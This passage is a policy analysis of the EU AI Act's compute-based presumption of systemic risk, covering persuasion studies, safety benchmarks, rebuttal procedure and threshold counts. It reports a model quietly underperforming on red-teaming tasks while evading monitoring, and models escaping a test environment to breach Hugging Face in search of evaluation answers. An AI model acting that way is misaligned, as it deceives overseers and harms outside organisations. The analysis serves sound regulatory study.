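Tests can also miss a model's capabilities. GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks, including attempts to find weaknesses in AI systems, without making this apparent, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one, because a model can deliberately perform below its ability but not above it.

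### Manipulation

Manipulation fits the third premise worst, because persuasive power depends only partly on general capability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations about political issues with almost 77,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Training models specifically to persuade made a bigger difference, and it made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

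That small model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the legal threshold. Someone who wanted to sway an election could therefore use a model that the presumption does not cover. However, the experiments measured the opinions of people who had agreed to take part in a conversation. Most voters will never have a long political discussion with a propagandist's chatbot, and the study does not show how many would change their vote.

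A leading model might still manipulate people in ways that a short conversation does not test, for example by running hundreds of false personas for months. Nobody has convincingly measured this. Until someone does, the risk of manipulation only weakly supports a rule that selects models by training compute.

### Incidents outside tests

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company discovered the intrusion and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been evaluating several models internally, including an unreleased one without the usual safety filters. The models escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the evaluation, according to The Record's *OpenAI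 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent accessed some internal datasets and service credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Many other companies build on those models, so an attacker who had altered them could have spread the harm across the value chain, which is a condition in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

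The incident is still important evidence for the third premise because it shows that a leading model can break into a real company without anyone intending harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. This undermines the idea that developers will reliably notice such problems without outside scrutiny.

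Criminals are also using AI, mostly less advanced models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers reportedly used AI against the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to ready-made attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

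The law defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models and places extra duties on their providers. If many attackers already get what they need from cheap models, those duties will not stop them. The duties could still help with abilities that cheap models do not yet have. Open-weight models trail the leaders in cybersecurity by some months, so testing the leaders also gives defenders some warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

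None of these incidents was a society-wide disaster. They support the claim that the risk of one is reasonably foreseeable, which is all the Act's definition requires, but they do not show how likely one is.

### What safety benchmarks can add

The Joint Research Centre's study of safety benchmarks, one of six studies that the European Commission published in October 2025, proposed using such benchmarks alongside capability tests to classify models. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) illustrate what this would involve in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. For their EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, they sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks in the code of practice and tested 18 models on them. A high score means a model behaves safely, for example by refusing to help with an attack.

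Because models may have seen the public questions during training, each item also appears in altered forms. The index rewords the request, changes its tone or framing, or asks the model to reconsider its answer. It also places the request in a simulated job with instructions, documents and earlier messages. Two language models grade most of the answers that a fixed rule cannot score. The average covers the altered forms, while the worst-case score uses only the model's lowest result on each item. These are five of the 18 models:

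| Model | Original requests | Simulated jobs | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 55.1 | 38.9 | 48.0 | 20.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell by about 20 points when a request came as part of a job, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose by five. A developer who tested only the original requests would have missed both changes.

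Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was 14 to 37 points below the average. Part of this gap would appear even if the models had no particular weakness and failed at random. In that case, a model that handles each of five versions of a request safely 90% of the time would handle all five safely only 59% of the time, a drop of 31 points. The worst case is still the more relevant figure for deliberate misuse, because a malicious user can keep trying until some wording works.

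Differences in the scores mostly reflect how developers trained their models to respond to dangerous requests, so the scores cannot show which models are the most advanced. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, behaved more safely on average than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but less safely than the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

Emmerson and colleagues let users add capability to the rating with the formula

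score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

where *s* is the safety score, *c* is a general capability score out of 100, and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability. Suppose a strong model has *s* = 90 and *c* = 60, and a weak one has *s* = 60 and *c* = 15. With *w* = 0, the strong model gets the better rating, 90 against 60. With *w* = 0.5, it gets only 60, and the weak model gets 71. The order depends on the weight, and no test result can tell a regulator which weight is correct.

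The measurement itself is doubtful for manipulation. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of altered requests still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% of the manipulation requests did. The scores are also easy to overinterpret. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the index, only ten felt they understood what its scores do not represent.

Safety benchmarks are therefore more useful for checking models after classification than for deciding which models to classify. They can help the Commission check whether a provider's safeguards still work when prompts are reworded or settings are realistic, which is part of the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. A good score means less for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals with further training.

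### Does capability in a test become harm in the world?

Sceptics can accept every test result above and still reject the third premise, because real companies have security teams, laboratory equipment breaks, and criminals make mistakes. The biology trial shows how large the gap between a test and practice can be. The gap is narrower in cybersecurity, where models have already broken into real systems. The premise also claims only that advanced capabilities bring a risk, so rejecting it requires showing that the remaining obstacles will almost certainly prevent harm, which tests without defenders cannot show.

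A more precise objection is that only added risk should count. If a criminal could do the same damage with a search engine and existing software, the model adds none. The NCSC's findings partly support it. According to Martin, the agency found that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new and that the tools gave AI agents no ability that a typical attacker lacks.

But the NCSC also found that AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. These advantages add risk even if every step of an attack is already known. A thief who can try every door in a city in one night is more dangerous than an equally skilled thief who can try ten. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing attackers' goals.

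The added-risk test also depends on what a new model is compared with. If each of ten successive models raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 10% over its previous level, no single release looks alarming, but together they make the disaster 2.6 times as likely. A regulator should therefore compare the risk after a model's release both with the risk under its predecessors and with the risk at a fixed date before any of them existed.

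Safeguards and defences are improving too. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that succeed is therefore 8.5%, down from 41%. A malicious user can offset some of this improvement by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, and the company may block the account first.

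On the defenders' side, AISI reports that its staff used leading models to search their own research platform for security faults, and found and fixed several real ones in two weeks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now repair hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in one month. Software with fewer flaws could leave everyone safer in the long run.

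Until then, many hospitals and small companies will remain exposed because they are slow to install repairs. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to benefit more than defenders at first, because organisations cannot yet rely on automated defences. AI safeguards can also hinder defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July intrusion with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work, and its staff had to use an open-weight model instead.

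Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case against the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to find uses for it, reorganise their work and satisfy safety rules. What a model can do in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of its near-term effects. They also argue that safety is not a property of a model, since the same text can be an advertisement or part of a fraud. They would therefore put most defences where the harm occurs, for example in email filters and software updates, and make society resilient instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

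They are right about ordinary businesses, but criminals don't have to go through procurement or safety certification. In September 2026, British officials had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the record number of software fixes. By late November, about seven months after a model first completed AISI's weakly defended range, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in attacks. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years. Both periods are much shorter than electrification took.

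Even so, the attacks seen so far fit part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The NCSC says that established security practices would prevent nearly all of them, so better defences may do more good at present than restrictions on models. But defenders also need to know which threats to expect. AISI's tests gave network operators warning that hardened systems may soon be vulnerable, so a rule requiring such tests supports the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

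The normal-technology argument is least convincing for harms that would be severe even if they happened only once. Slow adoption protects an economy from sudden change because thousands of organisations have to act before much changes, but a deliberately caused epidemic would require only one group to succeed.

### ESM3, a danger the presumption may miss

The third premise connects danger with leading general capabilities, but a narrow model can also be dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the duties that apply to the most advanced language models should also apply to ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. ESM3 learned from protein data much as a language model learns from text. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to develop medicines and vaccines, but Qureshi and colleagues fear it could also help someone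 develop a biological weapon.

To assess this, they divide a biological attack into seven stages, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Modest help at several stages can add up. If each stage had an independent 50% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed 0.8% of the time. Raising four of those chances to 60% would double this to 1.6%. But if one of the other three stages is nearly impossible, the whole attempt stays nearly impossible despite this help.

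Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments. Researchers disagree about how much biological tools help. Peppin and colleagues, whom Qureshi and colleagues cite, consider today's tools unlikely to increase real-world risk, while others expect AI to help considerably. No one has yet run a trial with ESM3 like the one with 153 novices and language models.

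The training compute needs a correction. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual approximation gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The higher figure applies only to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the filtered online service of its developer, EvolutionaryScale. Even that version was trained with about a tenth of the compute at which the presumption applies. The downloadable version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, is also far below the Commission's 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models. EvolutionaryScale removed the sequences of viruses and other dangerous agents from this version's training data, which should make it less useful for weapons,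 though someone with suitable data might train some of that knowledge back in.

Designation by the Commission would not depend on compute, and the Act lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3 produces none of the types of output that the Commission uses in its guidelines to identify such models. Qureshi and colleagues therefore conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

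They propose that the Commission interpret generality more broadly, so that a model with many uses within biology could qualify, and then designate ESM3. The Commission could do this quickly, since the guidelines are not binding. But it would require a very loose reading of the Act, because ESM3 can do almost none of what the most advanced general-purpose models can do outside protein science. The broader interpretation might also cover many harmless scientific models.

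They propose amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. This would be slower but would reflect the problem more accurately. It would require evidence of danger from the particular model, because size and compute are even weaker indicators of risk for a protein model than for a language model. They also suggest adding biological models to the Union's export controls, which could limit the models' spread to other countries but would not address misuse within the Union.

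Until the law changes, the rules for language models can cover a small part of this risk. Qureshi and colleagues point out that a language model with its safeguards bypassed could teach novices much of what they need to know to use a tool like ESM3. A provider of a systemic-risk model can test for such help by giving its model access to biological software and measuring how much more a novice then achieves.

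## Who must prove what: the presumption and how it is rebutted

Tests and incidents show that some leading models can be dangerous, but they do not settle what the law should assume about a model that nobody has tested yet. The argument addresses this with its fourth premise, which is that wrongly scrutinising a harmless model does less harm than missing a dangerous one, so the provider should have to show that its model is an exception. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the provider has to prove, what evidence it may use, and what it must do while it waits for a decision.

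### What a presumption does

Many legal systems presume that a married woman's husband is the father of her child. Nobody has to prove that he is, but a DNA test can rebut the presumption. The presumption determines who has to produce evidence and what the law assumes if nobody does.

The AI Act's presumption likewise infers a fact that is hard to establish, high-impact capabilities, from one that is easy to establish, training compute above 10^25 FLOP. Because the threshold is not part of the definition of high-impact capabilities, poor test results can still be evidence that a model above it lacks them. The provider may train and sell the model as long as it fulfils the extra duties. The presumption applies even if the Commission has not examined the model, so it is not a finding that the model is dangerous.

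Below the compute threshold, the burden of proof in practice shifts to the Commission. If it suspects that a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP matches the most capable models, it has to collect the evidence itself and designate the model. Two equally capable models can therefore temporarily have different legal status only because one was trained with more compute.

### Compute as a reason to look closer

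*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold for developers or regulators. A risk threshold limits the probability of a particular harm. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network. A compute threshold concerns only how much computation was used to train the model.

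Koessler and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute only as a first filter. Capability tests would then be a key trigger for further safety measures before release. In theory, these decisions should be based on estimates of the risk itself, but such estimates are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues would mainly use them to help set the capability thresholds.

Whether a developer may release a model should not depend on training compute alone, because nobody can convert 10^25 FLOP into a probability of harm. Suppose two models each took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and one can plan attacks on power grids while the other does little well except translate. A release rule based on compute would either ban both or allow both. If compute is instead used as a filter to select models for closer review, the translator is still flagged at first, but the review can correct that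 mistake.

The Act largely follows this reasoning. However, the paper is not independent support for compute thresholds, because Koessler also co-wrote the earlier defence of them with Heim.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The fourth premise favours the presumption when *p*, the probability that a model above the line is dangerous, exceeds *S* / (*S* + *M*), where *S* is the cost of scrutinising a harmless model and *M* the cost of missing a dangerous one. This assumes that scrutiny always averts the harm. If it averts only a fraction *e* of the harm, *eM* replaces *M* in the formula. The figures below are invented, but they show how far apart two reasonable people can be:

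| | Supporter (invented figures) | Critic (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, cost of scrutinising a harmless model | €5 million | €50 million |
| *M*, cost of missing a dangerous model | €10 billion | €1 billion |
| Presumption worthwhile if *p* exceeds | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| The same, if scrutiny averts a tenth of the harm | 0.5% | 33% |

Suppose the supporter and the critic agree that one model in a hundred above the line is dangerous. By the supporter's figures, scrutinising the other 99 costs €495 million and averts a loss of €10 billion. By the critic's figures, it costs €4.95 billion and averts a loss of €1 billion. They therefore reach opposite conclusions about the presumption even though they agree on how common dangerous models are.

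Part of the dispute over *S* is about what to include. Testing takes staff and computing time, and a provider may also release its model late or keep it out of the Union, but only the burden added by the presumption counts. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice and are implementing it. The presumption adds little for a company that would run much the same tests without the law, but much more for a small firm that has just crossed the threshold and has no safety team.

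Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rather strengthen defences where harm occurs than restrict models, would presumably choose a low *M* and a low *e*. Hooker's critique is mainly about *p*. If compute is a poor predictor of risk, models above the threshold are not much more likely to be dangerous than models below it, and the threshold is either set at the wrong level or based on the wrong measure.

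Supporters can also misuse the formula by setting *M* extremely high. With *S* at €5 million and *M* at €10 trillion, the presumption is worthwhile even if only one model in two million is dangerous. That would justify presuming systemic risk for almost any language model, including one that runs on a phone. So anyone who wants the presumption to apply only above a threshold needs evidence that dangerous models are concentrated there, not just that the possible disaster is large.

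A cheap exemption for harmless models can settle much of the disagreement. If the critic's harmless provider could obtain one for €1 million instead of spending €50 million on compliance, the critic's bar would fall from 4.8% to 0.1%. This works only if the procedure doesn't also exempt dangerous models, so its details matter.

### From notification to decision

The procedure can begin before the model exists. The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. A company that decides on 1 March to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has until 15 March, even if training begins in April. A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking compute, because later training could still take the model above it.

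In its notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. Article 52(2), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, allows the provider to present its arguments against classification "with its notification". In the example, the company would be arguing about a model it has not yet trained.

The Commission gives reasons for its decision. Before issuing a rejection, it sends the provider the draft decision, and the provider can respond and inspect the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

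The extra duties end only when the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the presumption is wrong and the model is harmless, the provider still has to bear the costs of compliance until then, and the longer the Commission takes to decide, the higher those costs are.

A provider granted an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that it supplied seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision, and it can separately designate the model on the basis of Annex XIII.

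A provider's duties apply from the moment its model meets the condition, even if the provider fails to notify the Commission. If the Commission discovers a model that it should have been notified about, it can designate the model and fine the provider.

Article 52(5) lets providers of designated models request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. The guidelines describe no equivalent for models that entered the upper tier through the presumption. This gap is odd because their providers may have had only forecasts to offer at the time. If a model turns out to be much less capable than predicted, its provider would have no clear procedure for presenting that new evidence.

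### What the provider can use as evidence

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The first argument is far easier to make because it requires only evidence that the model is less capable than the leading models, which tests can provide, whereas no set of tests can prove that a model is harmless. This answers part of the complaint that the law requires companies to prove a negative.

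The Commission does not count existing or planned safeguards, which makes it even harder for a provider to argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk. The provider can point only to features of the model itself, such as deliberate gaps in its training data.

To show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, the provider should submit benchmark results, or predicted results if the model is still in training. It can obtain predictions by training several smaller models in the same way and extrapolating from their scores. Suppose the Commission grants an exemption based on a forecast of 40% on a test where the leading models score 85%. If the finished model then scores 75%, the provider would almost certainly have to notify the Commission again.

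The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that could affect capability, including the model's design, size, training data and training methods, the tools it is likely to use and how much text it can process at once. These details make it harder to win an exemption with one table of low scores. A model may score poorly without tools and much better with a web browser and a command line, so a provider that plans to sell it with those tools should test it with them.

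Rebuttal requires arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Read literally, this requires more than raising some doubt but less than proving that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The same phrase appears in the Digital Markets Act, the Union's law on the largest online platforms, which presumes that companies above certain size thresholds are "gatekeepers" with special duties. Under that law, the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser in September 2023. It rejected those of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the Union's General Court upheld that decision in 2024.

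### A model two years behind the leaders

Suppose a company notifies the Commission in December 2026 of a finished model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model performs about as well as the best models of December 2024. The presumption applies, but the company has a strong case for an exemption.

The Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and here the excess is only 10%. It also compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so it doesn't matter that this one would have been a leader two years earlier. METR's time horizons would show the gap clearly, since the best public models now reach up to 27 hours and a model at the level of December 2024 would presumably reach less than one. The company should use such measures because its model might look only slightly worse than the leaders on a saturated benchmark.

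Exceptional skill in a single field would weaken the company's case for an exemption. If the model were mediocre overall but among the best at designing viruses, its average score would not reflect that danger, and the Commission should refuse the exemption or designate the model. Further training could also close much of the gap with the best models, as the rapid progress of reasoning models has shown, and the company would then have to notify the Commission again.

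One such exemption is easy to grant, but the exemption in Article 52 is meant for exceptional cases, and models like this will become common as training at 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper. Each request also takes time to check. If twenty providers a year asked for exemptions and each request occupied two specialists for three months, the requests would take up a quarter of the time of the AI Office's roughly 40 safety staff. Raising the threshold would be simpler than granting the same exemption repeatedly.

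Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Union's amending law of July 2026 left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged but required that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, without specifying an amount.

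### Should low scores be an automatic way out?

Some in the industry want benchmarks to be more than supporting evidence. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, dates from when the Commission was drafting its guidelines. It calls capability tests the best measure and proposes them as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. But it concedes that benchmarks do not yet offer legal certainty, because they saturate, change often and lack standard methods. It accepts compute as the most practical measure for now.

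The proposal fits the Act's concern with capability, and it would let a provider with a weak model know where it stood without waiting for a decision. But a provider that may choose the measure will choose the one that exempts it. Judging by the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, Meta could keep Llama 3.1 405B out of the upper tier by choosing benchmarks, and DeepSeek could keep DeepSeek-V3 out by choosing compute. A benchmark rule would have to add strong models to the tier as well as remove weak ones, and companies have less reason to ask for the additions.

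The submission makes a similar proposal for modified models. A draft of the code of practice exempted certain modified versions of a systemic-risk model from repeating the safety work, provided that, among other conditions, they scored no higher than the original on any leading general benchmark. The submission considers it sufficient if they score no higher in most of the relevant categories, and it suggests six:

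- general reasoning
- science and mathematics
- spatial understanding
- reasoning over long texts
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

A modified model could improve greatly in the last two, probably the most useful for hacking, and still meet this condition because the other four had not changed. The benchmark condition would no longer catch such a model, though the draft's other conditions might.

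It also objects, more persuasively, that counting cumulative compute could lead a developer just below 10^25 FLOP to avoid a small safety modification because the added training would push the model over the threshold. This incentive is real but affects few models. Later training of the size used for Tülu 405B, about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, would push a model over the threshold only if it were already within 0.005% of it.

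The main argument against letting providers rebut the presumption automatically is that they can deliberately lower their models' scores and know far more about their models than anyone else. They have the training data, the unpublished test results and the records of internal use. If the Commission had to prove that a model was advanced, a provider would have good reason to disclose as little as possible. When the burden of proof is on the provider, a provider with a weak model benefits from disclosing its records. If a provider has run dozens of tests and submits three, the Commission can reasonably ask about the others.

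However, putting the burden of proof on the provider lets it select the evidence. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may similarly reward artificially low estimates of risk. Providers can also be mistaken about their own models, as OpenAI was when its monitoring mostly failed to detect that GPT-6 Astra was underperforming on some tasks. Putting the burden on the provider therefore works well only if someone independent can check the evidence it submits.

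The AI Office is considering how to arrange such checks. On 27 November 2026 it published the European Commission's *Call for participants* for an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outsiders work with a provider's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period, with access like an employee's. The workshop will discuss whether these evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that the provider uses only internally, and on what grounds the provider may delay or black out parts of their report. The evaluations are meant to assess systemic risks, but the same access would help the Commission check a claim that a model is not among the most advanced.

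### The first months of enforcement

The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers where discussion is not enough. It made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but not all, because the Commission had already been in close contact with several.

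The safety questions were about how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and if the company still does not answer, it risks a fine.

On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent questions to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Many of the questions were about copyright, so the number does not show how many companies have systemic-risk models. Sending questions is a preliminary step and does not mean the Commission has opened a formal investigation.

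The AI Office has also begun to collect information from other sources. Mätzler notes that it has introduced a complaint tool and separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on general-purpose models. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for checking claims about capability, because an employee may know that a model did much better in internal tests than in the ones the provider submitted.

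By October, attention had turned to the summer's security incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

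The questions concern what providers do about risk, not whether their models belong in the upper tier, so they don't test the presumption. Neither Euractiv nor The Star mentions a designation or a provider contesting its classification. A dispute could remain private for some time, since providers send their notifications and arguments through a confidential online system. But the European Commission's *Article 52* provides, in paragraph 6, for a public list of systemic-risk models. A designated model should eventually appear on that list, but the only public sign of a successful rebuttal might be the model's absence from it.

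## Where to draw the line: fixed, moving and company-based thresholds

If the compute threshold were set at the right level, few providers would need an exemption. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, when only a handful of models exceeded it. Many more do now, and its critics disagree about whether to raise it, tie it to the leading models or replace it.

### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their uses and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament added one later, according to the European Parliament's history of the Act. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, says that models such as ChatGPT prompted the change while lawmakers were already working on the Act. CERRE criticizes the result because it sees a single-number threshold as a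 departure from the Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and considered the context of use.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties on the provider of every "foundation model", then the usual term for a large model that others can build on. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks whatever the model's size. France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that November. They argued that binding rules should apply to the uses of AI, and that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both young companies that hoped to compete with the American laboratories.

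The compromise of December 2023 was the two-tier system. The Parliament got documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models of every size, and the three governments got an assurance that the heavier duties would fall on very few companies. This required a way to identify those companies. The Commission explained at the time that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would capture OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for the largest first-generation Gemini, which puts both above the threshold.

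The Act does not derive the threshold from a level of danger. The negotiators had particular models in mind and chose a round number just below those models' training compute. The assurance to European companies did not last long. Mistral Large appeared in February 2024, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

### How many models have crossed it

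Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. The list ends in mid-2025, so the present total is higher. Three of the 33 generate video, and one was still in training.

Many of the entries are educated guesses. Epoch AI calls nine of its estimates precise, 14 imprecise and ten speculative. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI often infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute is known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, but the true figure, 7.9 × 10^24, is below it. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the estimate in the data of Mertens and colleagues. Both are above the threshold, but they would lead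 to very different conclusions about how far ahead the leaders are.

Two Tech Jacks Solutions reports from spring 2026 give seemingly conflicting counts of models above the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* gave a count of 12 in April, and *The 44x Problem* gave more than 30 twelve days later. The website credits both numbers to Epoch AI and suggests that the jump came from new releases or a change of method. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that Epoch AI had already counted 30 such models in April 2025. A running total could hardly have fallen to 12 a year later, so the lower number is almost certainly wrong as a count of models. It may be a count of companies, since the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. Nobody has confirmed this, and the website notes that the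 data behind its figures have "no working URL".

Kumar and Manning also forecast how the number will grow. They project the total computing power used for AI, assume that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release, and divide that share among large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts, with the 90% range in brackets:

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
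|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column counts one year's models, while the others are running totals. Subtracting the previous year's total from each running total gives comparable yearly counts. About 48 new models would cross the fixed threshold in 2028, compared with about 15 for the relative one.

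The forecast could be too low, because it leaves out modified versions of existing models and its database misses some obscure models, or too high, because it includes models that nobody offers in Europe. Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023 and found that every actual count was within the predicted range, but they had fitted the method to the same years, which makes the test less convincing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same database and reaches a similar result, about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

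These numbers matter because the Commission has few people to supervise the models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. With 77 models above the threshold, each employee would be responsible for about two, and by the end of 2028 for between four and five. The work does not grow quite as fast as the number of models. Campos (2025), who runs SaferAI, an organisation that advises governments and companies on managing AI risk, explains in *The EU Code of Practice* that a provider that has shown its largest model to be safe has little extra to do for its smaller models with similar safeguards.

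### The American rules

American lawmakers have set their compute thresholds ten times higher than Europe's, and most of their rules also take money into account:

| Rule | Main threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (federal) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
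| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations, with more duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came out in October 2023, a few weeks before the European compromise. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting parameters, and what their safety tests had found. The order was aimed at models that could seriously threaten security or public health, but it did not presume that a model above the threshold was one of them. The threshold only determined who had to report until the Commerce Department could define something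 better. The lower threshold for biology would have covered the largest version of ESM3, the protein model that the AI Act's compute threshold misses. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

SB 1047 would have gone much further by requiring developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down, and by barring them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Of the American rules, this bill came closest to the European argument, because it treated size and cost as sufficient reason for precautions before anyone had found a danger. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

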